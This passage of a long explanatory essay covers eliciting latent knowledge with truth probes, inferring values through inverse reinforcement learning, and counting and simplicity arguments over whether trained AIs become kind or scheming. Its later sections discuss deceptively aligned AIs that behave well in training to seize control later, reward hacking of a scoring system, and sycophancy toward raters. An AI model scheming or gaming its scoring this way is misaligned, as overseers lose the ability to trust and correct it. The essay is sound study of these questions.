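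One early test used "quirky" models, which researchers had fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reports that probes, which are very short reporters, usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one, especially in the middle layers. But the researchers had trained these errors into models that already knew the answers.

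*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) has a similar limit. It defines a model's *default belief* as the answer the model gives consistently, over five attempts, when it acts as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers then keep only the questions on which this answer is correct. That makes sense for a test of lie detectors, but it leaves out the questions that ELK is about, where people can't check the answer.

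There may not be a single truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements. From the fourth layer on, they were almost perfect on statements of the same kind. The usual score for a probe is *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On statements containing "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe would do this if it tracked whether "Paris" and "France" go together, regardless of the "not". Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

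Two studies disagree about how far such probes generalise. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common, and concluded that a language model has several incompatible representations of truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better than probes trained on 70% of the exam questions and tested on the rest. This result is encouraging for ELK, which needs reporters that learn from easy cases and work on hard ones.

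Even a good truth probe can only detect what the model has learned. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes implanting false facts in language models. The models' representations of these falsehoods came to resemble those of true statements, and truth probes tended to classify them as true. A direct translator should do the same, since it reports the model's beliefs even when they are wrong, but so would a probe that tracked what the training documents asserted.

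### Truth against human opinion

Experiments that separate truth from what people think are more relevant to the choice between the two reporters. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) did this with beliefs from earlier eras. A probe that separated what an era believed from what it considered false pointed almost at right angles to the truth probe. The model therefore seems to represent the two separately, which would give both reporters a short description. The researchers caution that truth probes may track how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

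*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that uses no human labels. It searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On a task where language models are much better than people, this method reached 80% accuracy, as high as training with the correct labels. Five human annotators averaged about 60%, so a simulator of them would have scored about the same. But nobody trained the model to match the annotators, so the main pressure towards a simulator was absent. The method also works only for concepts that stand out to the model. When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

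Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the two reporters against each other, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of school maths problems, and tested how well many probes and prompting methods could tell them apart. They then added a note to one solution in each pair, chosen at random, saying that some character agreed with it. A method that tracked only the truth would lose no accuracy, while one that tracked only the character's opinion would be right half the time.

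Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, so they seem to have tracked the character's opinion to some extent. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that opinion is more prominent in the model than punctuation or tense, so methods that search for the most prominent pattern are more likely to find it.

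They also used comments by politicians and other public figures, each labeled for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a comment was accurate, almost every method gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. The only exceptions combined many probes. This failure differs from human simulation, since political leaning is neither the truth nor what a viewer would believe about it. It supports the view that there are many alternatives to the translator.

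These experiments did not include a reporter trained by fine-tuning a large network on the judgements of people who can be fooled. Such a reporter would be large enough to contain its own model of the viewer, so the lengths in the table would matter again.

One of the probes did follow ELK's plan of training on easy questions. Canavan and colleagues trained it on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.87 on the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which is impressive for such an unrelated task, but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-weight version. Another probe, trained on equal numbers of safe and malicious commands, reached 0.75 on the smaller model, so that model contained information about the difference that the first probe missed.

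## Inferring a person's values from their behaviour

An AI that reports honestly whether the diamond is still in the vault also needs to know what its owner wants. One way to find out is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts with a person's behaviour and works out which rewards would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from rewards to behaviour.

The natural explanation of a person's behaviour is that they want certain things and pursue them with some skill and the usual human biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that exotic explanations predict exactly the same behaviour and are about as simple or simpler, but get the person's values completely wrong.

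### Planners and rewards

They describe a person with two functions. The *reward function* R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, and represents what the person wants. The *planner* p turns a reward function into a *policy* π, a complete account of what the person would do in every situation. All the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness belongs to the planner. A planner and a reward function fit the person if

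p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer can't help.

Suppose Ann always picks cake when someone offers her cake or fruit. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is rational and likes cake | Take the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Ann is anti-rational and dislikes cake | Take the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
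| Ann follows a fixed rule and has no preferences | Take cake, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

The same trick works for any policy, however foolish. We can write a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and a planner that always takes the highest reward will reproduce the policy. If Ann locks herself out of her house, this explanation implies that she wanted to. A planner can also output π whatever the rewards are, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

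This matters a lot for an AI that is trying to help. Suppose it can give Ann up to ten slices of cake and decides on x. If she likes cake, she misses out on 10 − x slices, and if she dislikes it, she gets x slices too many. At least one of these numbers is five or more. The general result, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt and colleagues, is that whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible for some reward function. As with the cake, the regrets for R and −R add up to the difference between the best and worst outcomes, so they can't both be less than half of it.

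### The theorem on simplicity

A simplicity prior usually solves problems of this kind, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it doesn't obviously work here. The proof is short:

1. Take the simplest planner and reward function that fit the person.
2. Apply the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy π.
3. Build a planner that outputs π whatever the rewards, and pair it with a reward of zero for everything.

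Steps 2 and 3 need only a short program, and its length doesn't depend on how complicated the person is. If K is the length of the shortest description, then

K(fixed rule, no preferences) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c

where c is a small constant. The rational and anti-rational explanations in the table have the same guarantee. Armstrong and Mindermann call all three *degenerate*. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, meaning one in which these conversions really are short. Counting run time as well as length doesn't help, because the fixed rule runs as fast as the policy itself.

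But even a small constant can greatly change the probabilities. If c is 200 bits and the reasonable explanation is the simplest, the fixed rule is up to 2²⁰⁰ times less likely under the simplicity prior. To show that the prior prefers a degenerate explanation, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the reasonable explanation to be clearly longer than the simplest. They conjecture that it is and argue for this informally.

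One of their arguments is that a reasonable explanation has to include exact facts about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that separates Ann's tastes from her biases has to include the strength of this effect for every product. The fixed rule treats nothing as a bias, so it needs no such facts. People also disagree about what counts as rational, both across cultures and within them, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Picking one reasonable explanation therefore seems to require information that isn't in the behaviour.

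This is suggestive, but an explanation can contain more information than the behaviour without taking more bits to write down. Ann's brain may have something like wants and biases, and the shortest program that reproduces everything she does may have to represent them. In that case, describing her biases would take no extra bits. The argument also seems to prove too much, since a physicist could describe the history of the universe as an empty beginning plus a "law" that lists every later event, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no help in finding the laws of physics.

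The anti-rational explanation is harder to dismiss. If we take any reasonable account of Ann, reverse every reward, and have the planner treat each reward as its opposite, the two reversals cancel and the predicted behaviour stays the same. A program that looks for the lowest number is no longer than one that looks for the highest, so simplicity gives us little reason to prefer the original account to one on which Ann wants the exact opposite. One bit of information would be enough to choose between them, but we can't get it from her behaviour.

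### Values as variables in a predictor

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the whole policy in advance, but a real AI has to predict people from limited data with limited computation, which may push it towards representing their values. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* expects an efficient model of anything that depends on human behaviour to include human values as "somewhat explicit variables", because people are enough like goal-seekers that predicting them as such takes little computation. The commenter also expects, less confidently, a variable for what people would come to value after more thought. For example, it helps someone watching a young cousin grow up to have some idea of what the cousin will care about as an adult.

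If Ann chooses between every possible pair of 1,000 dishes, a table of her choices takes 499,500 bits. If her choices are consistent, a ranking of the dishes predicts every choice and takes only about 8,500 bits.

So it makes sense for a predictor to store the ranking. But the reversed ranking takes just as many bits, and predicts just as well when paired with a planner that always picks the lower dish. The fixed-rule explanation can use the ranking too, as a compact list of habits. Simplicity can therefore lead an AI to a variable that matches Ann's tastes exactly without determining whether the variable stands for what she likes, what she dislikes or what she does out of habit.

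Looking inside Ann's head might settle this, but only if the observer knows what the parts of her brain represent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, whose hand loses only to one unlikely pair of cards. Her opponent, Bob, is playing very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and expect to win, judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob and expect to lose, judging by his confidence. The call fits both of these opposite motives. The procedure in her brain would show which one she has, but only to an observer who knows which part represents her chance of winning.

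Even knowing an agent's complete program may not be enough to infer its values. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a simple machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. We know everything about how the machine works, but we still can't say whether the switch coerces it, frees it from coercion or changes what it enjoys.

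Current AI systems also often fail to infer preferences from behaviour when there is a right answer. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named about 63% of preferences for particular options and 52% of preferences about the order of steps. After demonstrations in which someone always washed fruit before cutting it, the model often started by cutting it.

### What people say they value

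People write about their values as well as their choices. If Ann writes that she wishes she ate less cake, she seems to be telling us that eating so much cake is a bias. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) goes further and argues that human values lie largely in a web of concepts that we learn through language and culture. If so, a model trained on enough text should learn much of that web.

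Writing is also behaviour, though. The complete policy already includes every sentence Ann would write, and the fixed rule predicts both her sentences and her choices. Her words are evidence of what she wants only if we assume that she is usually sincere and knows herself fairly well. These assumptions are sensible but sometimes fail. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites classic research finding that people have limited insight into the causes of their own judgements, and a later experiment in which people explained choices they had never made. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that people's stated preferences tend to reflect ideals or what sounds good to others, while their choices reflect trade-offs.

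In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a critic of the goal-seeking argument considered this gap a key reason "value alignment" is incoherent. The first commenter replied that a good predictor would represent both kinds of preference, because people's picture of themselves affects what they do. The commenter added that knowing what people are trying and failing to express would also help the predictor, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes. The critic accepted that a very capable AI would understand all this, but doubted that either kind of preference extends coherently to circumstances very different from our own.

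A predictor could end up with several variables that could each plausibly count as a person's values. For example, a smoker might buy a packet every day and promise every January to stop. An AI could predict him better if it represented how much he craves cigarettes, what he says about smoking, and what he would say after a year without smoking. If someone then trains the AI to give him "what he wants", all three variables are already available, and the craving may best predict his next purchase. A variable can be excellent for prediction without being what the smoker would endorse, much as a human simulator can give the same answers as an honest reporter.

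Experiments suggest that language models do form variables for values, but not always the ones we would want. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) looked for ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges them in a circle with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The directions for these values inside a language model formed a roughly similar pattern. But *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found many cases in which models mixed up moral, grammatical and economic value. Such a model may represent "good" as covering kind acts, correct sentences and expensive watches.

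### Are human values a natural abstraction?

Some defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis apply it only to the *things* people care about. Two people can share the concept of liberty and disagree completely about how much it matters. Others think the hypothesis fails for values themselves, because values differ too much between cultures, and that the number of coherent moralities may be unlimited.

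The evidence across cultures is mixed. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) describes Schwartz's ten values as validated across cultures, which suggests at least a shared vocabulary. But it also compared the morals that people and GPT-4o drew from stories, and the people's morals fitted the ten values less well. With GPT-4o as the judge, 35.9% of the human morals expressed none of the values, compared with 2.6% of the model's. With Gemini as the judge, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%, so the results depend heavily on which model is the judge. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' decisions on moral dilemmas in several languages with the values of native speakers and found little evidence of a structure that held across languages, though this may reflect the models as much as the people.

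If cultures share the basic values and differ only in priorities, the differences take little information to describe. There are about 3.6 million ways to rank ten values, so 22 bits are enough to specify anyone's ranking. An AI could then learn the shared concepts from everyone and a few extra bits about each person. Real priorities also depend on the situation, so 22 bits is a lower limit, but the estimate shows that disagreement between cultures doesn't by itself make values hard to learn.

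It does make it unclear what "human values" refers to. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* asks which version of the concept has the simplest representation, because an AI would be expected to use that one. That version may not be the one that matters for safety, which is the set of values we would be happy for a powerful AI to pursue if we were fully informed. Yudkowsky's worry that values are reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the minds that hold them, would remain even if every culture agreed.

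### Assumptions beyond simplicity

People regularly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that observation alone can't supply, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope a few simple assumptions of this kind would let an AI infer the rest from data.

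A commenter on Armstrong's post thought obvious examples would be enough. Someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, is evidently not anti-rational. Armstrong agreed that each such example rules out some reward functions, but thought a great many wrong ones would remain, and that ruling them all out would amount to writing down human values by hand. The commenter replied that far fewer of the remaining reward functions would be harmful. Neither could say how many examples would be needed.

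The most common assumption is *noisy rationality*, on which people usually choose what they value most but sometimes slip:

P(action) ∝ exp(value of the action)

If Ann picks cake 88% of the time, the model infers that she values it two units more than fruit, because the odds are about 7.4 to 1 and e² is about 7.4. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that with a planner of this type, the only ambiguity left along the paths people actually take is *shaping*, such as a bonus for arriving somewhere that the person loses on leaving. Shaping doesn't change which course of action is best. But the inference depends almost entirely on the assumed planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that such a model can explain any policy that gives every action some chance, and that the reward it infers need not be the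 person's own if the assumption is wrong. For example, if Ann is struggling to give up cake, the model will still infer that she values it.

Later work tries to learn the biases as well. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) accepts that some assumption is necessary, since a person who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises its opposite, but it assumes only a weaker form of noisy rationality. In an early version, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, a flexible planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to the person's systematic mistakes. Starting near rationality supplies the missing information about whether Ann likes cake or hates it.

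The assumptions don't have to be perfect, but *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. This could happen under noisy rationality, where someone who picks an option once in a thousand times dislikes it by 6.9 units, and someone who picks it once in a million times dislikes it by 13.8. Their behaviour is almost identical, but the second person's dislike is twice as strong. Under an extra condition on the person's policy, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In the paper's experiments, better models of people consistently led to better estimates of their rewards.

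Even the right reward function may not make an AI safe. If Ann is less than fully rational, an AI could get her more of what she wants by taking her decisions away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet capture self-determination, so an AI would also need an account of how much self-determination matters.

Armstrong has since become somewhat more hopeful about simplicity. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he said that human values have no true essence. People have pieces of values that apply to familiar situations, and an AI would have to extend them to new ones, much as later generations extended "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He discussed an AI trained on videos of happy people. The goal that best fits its training is to produce more such videos, but he believes that "make actual people happy"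 ranks close behind for an AI with a good model of the world, and far ahead of anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If so, people could rule out the videos and find something close to what they meant among the other high-ranking goals, as they did when they chose between the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. He hasn't proved this, and he thinks it will mostly take experiments to find out how well it works for human values.

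## A language model trained on the words of kind people

A company can build a chatbot that behaves kindly by training a language model on the words of kind people until the model writes what they would write. The company doesn't first have to work out anyone's values or separate a user's tastes from her biases, because the model learns to answer her as a considerate friend would.

The company can check only the model's words. In the natural mechanism, the model writes a kind reply because it will do the reader good. In an exotic mechanism, the model works out what a kind person would write and writes it for some other reason. Both mechanisms can produce the same reply on every training example, and researchers disagree about which is simpler.

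### Predicting a person and being like them

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a language model learns to predict the people whose text it reads, not to be like them, and that predicting them can be much harder. Anyone with a calculator can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that has read the product has to factorise it to predict the primes. People also make mistakes without trying, whereas a predictor has to know which mistake a particular person will make. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress, who can play a careless man without being careless herself, by guessing what he would get wrong.

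She could play a kind nurse in the same way, and her performance wouldn't be much evidence that she is kind herself. Yudkowsky thinks it would be surprising if a model that had learned such a different task ended up thinking as people do.

His most striking examples need a nearly perfect predictor, and real models have limited computation. One commenter pointed out that running the process that caused a systematic mistake is often the way to predict it that takes the least computation, while random mistakes aren't worth predicting. Another suggested comparing a model's direct forecasts of the news with those it makes by predicting what a person would write while thinking the question through. If the second kind is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human thought. This commenter agreed that a perfect predictor wouldn't need to copy human thought, but expected AI to transform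 the world long before it got that good.

So the simplest mechanism may depend on how accurate the predictions have to be. At moderate accuracy, copying people's reasoning could be the shortest solution, but at very high accuracy a much less human mechanism could replace it. Even a model that copies a kind person's reasoning doesn't necessarily share that person's motive.

### Where human kindness came from

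In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Nate Soares argues that AIs are unlikely to come to care about others. He is responding to the hope that any young mind will do so if it grows up among others and is rewarded for treating them well. Human history gives this hope some support, since we are fairly good at spotting people who only pretend to care, and sociopaths haven't outbred everyone else.

Soares thinks kindness helped our ancestors have more children, presumably by making alliances easier, but that many other traits could have had the same effect, such as a reputation for honesty or a mind that others can easily read. Even creatures that adopt some of their allies' goals can differ in how far they adopt them, how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice. If an alien mind differed from ours in all these details, we might not recognise the result as kindness.

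His most specific argument is about empathy. A brain that can model itself can save effort by using the same machinery to model other people, since their brains are much like its own. When I imagine your pain, my brain then represents it in the same format as my own pain, so imagining it can easily make me feel pain too. An AI might have several separate parts that serve the functions pain serves in us, and it might model humans in a quite different format, so it wouldn't have the shortcut that gave us empathy.

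This is a simplicity argument too. The shortest way for a human brain to predict other people happens to involve empathy, but the shortest way for a differently built mind may not, just as a string that a short program can produce in one programming language may need a longer program in another. One reader thought "Niceness is contingent" would have been a better title, because kindness is common in nature. That seems fair, though the animals that show it are related to us.

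Quintin Pope replied that language models do have the shortcut. A model uses much the same machinery to represent the character it plays as to represent everyone else in the text. Attention also moves information between positions, so features that represent somebody's distress can carry over to the position where the model is computing its next word. But Pope called such a bias very weak, since plenty of people enjoy imagining their enemies in terrible pain.

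That example shows a gap in the argument from shared machinery. A nurse and a torturer can have equally good models of someone's pain, and may even build them in the same way. They differ in whether the pain counts for or against an action, and reversing that takes very little information, as in the account on which Ann hates cake. Pope also argued that training on human writing gives networks somewhat human biases, but he expected a full review of the evidence to favour this view only slightly or moderately, with unclear implications for alignment.

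### Does the inside matter?

Zack M. Davis put the dispute into a series of dialogues between Simplicia, who is fairly hopeful about current training methods, and Doomimir, who argues much as Yudkowsky does. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Doomimir says that predicting the conversation in a bar doesn't make you drunk. Simplicia asks whether the same reasoning would show that a network that predicts the answers to modular sums isn't really adding. Those networks do add, by representing numbers as positions on circles, so the training data were enough to produce the intended function.

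Doomimir answers that doing arithmetic is just a matter of knowing how. Being drunk involves more than knowing how to talk like a drunk, so a predictor can have that knowledge without being drunk. This is a good distinction, and kindness is like drunkenness in this respect, because someone can know exactly what a kind person would say and still not care.

Simplicia then asks why this should matter. She argues that an image generator can do a commissioned artist's job even though it doesn't work like a human artist. Likewise, whether the actress is sober makes no practical difference if she never leaves character.

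Doomimir objects that messy tasks have no unique solution. He argues that whatever solution training finds will have "weird squiggles", inputs that the network treats as ordinary but people would not, and that a powerful AI searching for extreme options will find them. Simplicia replies that separately trained word embeddings are nearly alike, and that many failures of image classifiers come from real patterns in the photographs that people can't see, which suggests that better training can fix them. Both facts are encouraging evidence that training is predictable. But different networks also learned the same invisible patterns, so training can predictably produce concepts unlike human ones.

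Doomimir also doubts that a model of a kind person would end up controlling the AI. An AI trained on human ratings needs such a model to work out which replies people will approve of. It doesn't follow that the model controls the AI, any more than your beliefs about what your boss wants control your brain. Simplicia thinks this assumes that an agent with its own aims existed before training. She says a language model is itself the model, rather than an agent that has one.

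This exchange matters most for the simplicity argument. If a network predicts a kind speaker's next word directly from its representation of the speaker, an agent with other aims behind that representation is extra machinery, and a preference for short mechanisms should remove it. Doomimir replies that hard tasks require a general ability to search for plans, which can serve any goal, and that a system with this ability needs something like a slot for the goal. If Doomimir is right, the machinery is there anyway, and the open question is which goal fills the slot.

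He adds that human raters make mistakes, so training will favour an AI that models the raters over one that is simply good. Simplicia cites an experiment in which networks learned to read handwritten digits from twenty noisy labels for every correct one. Twenty random labels spread over ten digits give each digit about two, so the correct digit still gets about three labels to every other digit's two. It loses this lead when the mistakes are systematic, as they were for the labeller who took every zirconia for a diamond. Raters who consistently prefer flattery to unwelcome advice also make a systematic mistake.

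Simplicia insists that if a model is only acting, its behaviour must differ under some conditions. Doomimir agrees but says those conditions may not be safe to test. A con man who borrows five dollars and returns it has behaved exactly like an honest man, but he may have repaid it so that he could borrow more. So good behaviour would be enough if the model behaved well in every situation, including those where a test could be fatal. A reader who reviewed the dialogue more than a year later noted that we still couldn't tell from it whether Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, is nice or only acting nice.

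### Many shapes that pass one test

Some people think kindness is unlikely simply because so many other mechanisms would pass the same training. Duncan Sabien illustrated this argument with coloured shapes in a 2025 article for general readers. A teal shape stands for the training data. Training produces a black shape, the AI, which has to match the teal one wherever the developers test it. In Sabien's illustration, countless black shapes do this equally well, and most of them extend in directions nobody intended.

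Davis objected that the analogy ignores how complicated the shapes are. He argued that networks tend to learn simple functions, so the sprawling shapes rarely come up, and that if the analogy were right, it would be hard to explain why image classifiers or chatbots work at all. Davis also cited a 2018 result that researchers can move from one trained network to another along a continuous path of weights without the error rising much. He took this as a sign that training is fairly regular, contrary to the suggestion in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that two training runs might give an AI different preferences.

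Sabien accepted that the bias towards simple functions is real, but didn't think it was strong enough to solve the problem. Another participant made what seems to be a better reply, that the simplest shape that fits the data may still look strange to us because the data contain regularities we haven't noticed. Davis agreed, and gave the invisible patterns in photographs as an example. He denied only that the *number* of possible shapes is the reason for concern. He thought pessimists have to show that the simplest function is a bad one.

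He saw some reason for optimism while models learn mostly from human writing, because nobody has to write down the whole of human values if the model can pick them up from examples. He expected this advantage to shrink as more of a model's ability came from reinforcement learning, where a model learns the wrong thing if the reward is badly chosen, and from data that other AIs wrote too fast for people to read.

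### Counting goals

A more technical version of the same dispute concerns AIs that behave well on purpose. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who posed the ELK problem, compares the AI's trainers to a child who has inherited a large company and must hire someone to run it. The candidates include saints, who want to help the child; sycophants, who want the child to be pleased with them; and schemers, who want the company and will act like saints until they have it. An AI is *scheming*, or *deceptively aligned*, if it performs well in training because that will help it get something else later.

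Joe Carlsmith described a counting argument for schemers in a 2023 report. A saint needs one of a few particular goals, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost all of them give it a reason to do well in training and survive. Schemers are in that sense more numerous, so other things being equal we should expect a schemer.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Networks trained to add two four-digit numbers generalise to new sums, but a counting argument implies that they should fail. The task has 100 million possible inputs and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of possible functions has more than 430 million digits. Fixing the answers to 992 training sums removes only about 4,300 of those digits, and nearly all the remaining functions get nearly all the other sums wrong.

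Training can also reach the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained classifiers to be nearly perfect on the training data but close to guessing on new examples. Many of these classifiers had weights close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% of the new examples right.

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when nobody has a reason to favour one. It works for dice because people make them so that each face is equally likely to land up. Elsewhere, the probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes.

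*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. "Random" has no meaning here until we specify how the line is drawn. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line at right angles to it, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

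Steven Byrnes thinks the parody doesn't refute the argument when it is stated properly. In a comment on the essay, he describes a prior over strings of bits. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness". If the specification stops after "is", whatever is in the next bits of memory becomes the goal, and nearly all possible values of those bits give the AI a goal other than helpfulness. Counting those values and measuring the length of the string are equivalent calculations.

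This also explains why networks generalise. Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of storage. A 100-bit program leaves 900 bits free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings run it, while a 400-bit program leaves 600 bits free, so 2⁶⁰⁰ settings do. Counting settings instead of functions therefore favours the short program by 2³⁰⁰ to 1, and the short program is usually the one that implements the rule for addition.

CoinRun agents learned to pursue the coin once its position varied a little in training. Byrnes argues that more varied data won't pick out the kind goal in the same way, because a schemer gives the right replies in training whatever its goal is. Varied levels worked in CoinRun because the agents couldn't scheme.

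The result then depends on how many extra bits it takes to specify a schemer. Suppose, as for the diamond goal, that naming one of about a million concepts takes 20 bits, that only one of them is kindness, and that scheming requires s bits of machinery that a kind AI doesn't need. All the schemers together are then 2²⁰⁻ˢ times as likely as the kind AI.

| Extra bits needed for scheming | Odds |
|---|---|
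| 0 | About a million to 1 for a schemer |
| 10 | About a thousand to 1 for a schemer |
| 20 | Even |
| 30 | About a thousand to 1 for the kind AI |

Byrnes would put s close to zero, because he is discussing a powerful AI that can already plan and deceive. He says the complexity of these abilities is irrelevant once we have assumed that the AI has them. But the AI needn't use them to produce every kind sentence, and connecting them to those sentences also takes some bits. The count of goals is also too pessimistic. If a thousand of the million concepts were close enough to kindness to be safe, every row would move by about ten bits in the kind AI's favour. And a goal that concerns only the current conversation gives the AI no reason to scheme for the future.

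Davis had praised Belrose and Pope's central point, but after reading Byrnes he lowered his rating of the essay from +9 to +1. He said he had been assuming that networks also prefer mechanisms that take few steps.

### Simple functions and simple mechanisms

The two sides of this argument are often addressing different questions. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who expects deceptive alignment by default, replied to the essay by arguing that one should count algorithms rather than functions. Belrose rejected this, saying that she was counting functions directly and that Kolmogorov complexity isn't the right theory for neural networks. She accepts that networks favour "simple" functions in some sense, but "would be shocked if it has anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity".

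The two ideas can differ greatly, as the digits of π show. Their Kolmogorov complexity is low, but they would score as complex under an ordinary compression method, which detects no pattern in them. The experiments on networks with random weights used such a method. Like π, a schemer might have a short internal description but complicated behaviour.

A schemer's behaviour is a complicated function, because describing it means saying that the schemer is kind except in the rare situations where it could safely take control, and then listing what those situations look like. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. But the schemer's mechanism can be described as a goal and a general ability to plan, and the switch in behaviour follows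 from these without a list of exceptions. Evidence that networks tend to learn simple functions therefore counts against schemers only if the bias is towards simple behaviour.

The usual training of chatbots has the same ambiguity. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it to get high ratings while penalising it for straying from the original model. As Belrose and Pope note, this works like updating a prior on evidence. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result is

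P(reply) ∝ P₀(reply) × exp(rating / β)

where P₀ is the original model's probability. If an ordinary reply had a probability of 1 in 10 and a bizarre one had 1 in a billion, the bizarre reply would need a rating 18.4β higher to become equally likely. So this training is very different from searching all possible programs for one that gets good ratings. But the penalty applies to words. A mechanism that writes the same kind replies for an ulterior reason doesn't pay it.

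Belrose and Pope doubt that an AI has an ulterior reason separate from its behaviour. They think an AI learns many rules of thumb that apply in different contexts, and that "goal" is our name for a pattern in the resulting behaviour. Their example is a hospital system that asks a language model for N surgical plans, scores each plan for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If N were very large, the system would find plans that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as telling staff to clean the operating theatre forever, but it wouldn't blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

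The example makes scheming seem less likely in a system of that design. But the outcome is still bad for the patient, and the endless cleaning looks a lot like one of Doomimir's squiggles. The wider claim, that producing the right behaviour in every likely situation is all that matters in practice, also leaves out the unlikely situations in which a schemer would act.

Some later contributors take a middle position. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* accepts counts as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how training really works. It compares friendliness in an AI to legs in an animal. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Evolution produced legs anyway, because they were useful. Nobody knows how hard it is to build a training process that favours "don't kill us" as strongly as evolution favoured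 legs.

A commenter who defended counting arguments thought that very few of the possible settings of a giant network's weights would produce a friendly superintelligence. But the same commenter guessed that the chance was roughly 20% for an AI built from a model pretrained on human text, and perhaps 50% after further training. These were the first numbers that came to mind, but they imply that the outcome depends almost entirely on the details of training.

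### What scheming would cost

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger compares three ways for an AI to do exactly what its trainers want, to estimate which one training would favour. He borrows an analogy from the researcher Buck Shlegeris about three men who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he cares about doing whatever the Bible says, and studies it to find out. Blaise Pascal, who represents the scheming AI, follows it because he has worked out that this is the safest bet for his own future.

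An AI of any of these types needs a detailed understanding of the world and a way of making plans. *How likely is deception alignment in practice?* (2023), a set of notes on Hubinger's analysis, writes the whole model as a sum:

model = world model + planning procedure + goal

The first two terms are similar for all three models, so the difference in length comes from the goal. The Jesus model has to store human values in full. The Luther model can store a pointer to the part of its world model that represents what the trainers want, which is much shorter. The Pascal model can have whichever long-term goal is shortest. Carlsmith points out that Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the algorithm's code, and on this measure the Pascal model, which is the schemer, is the simplest.

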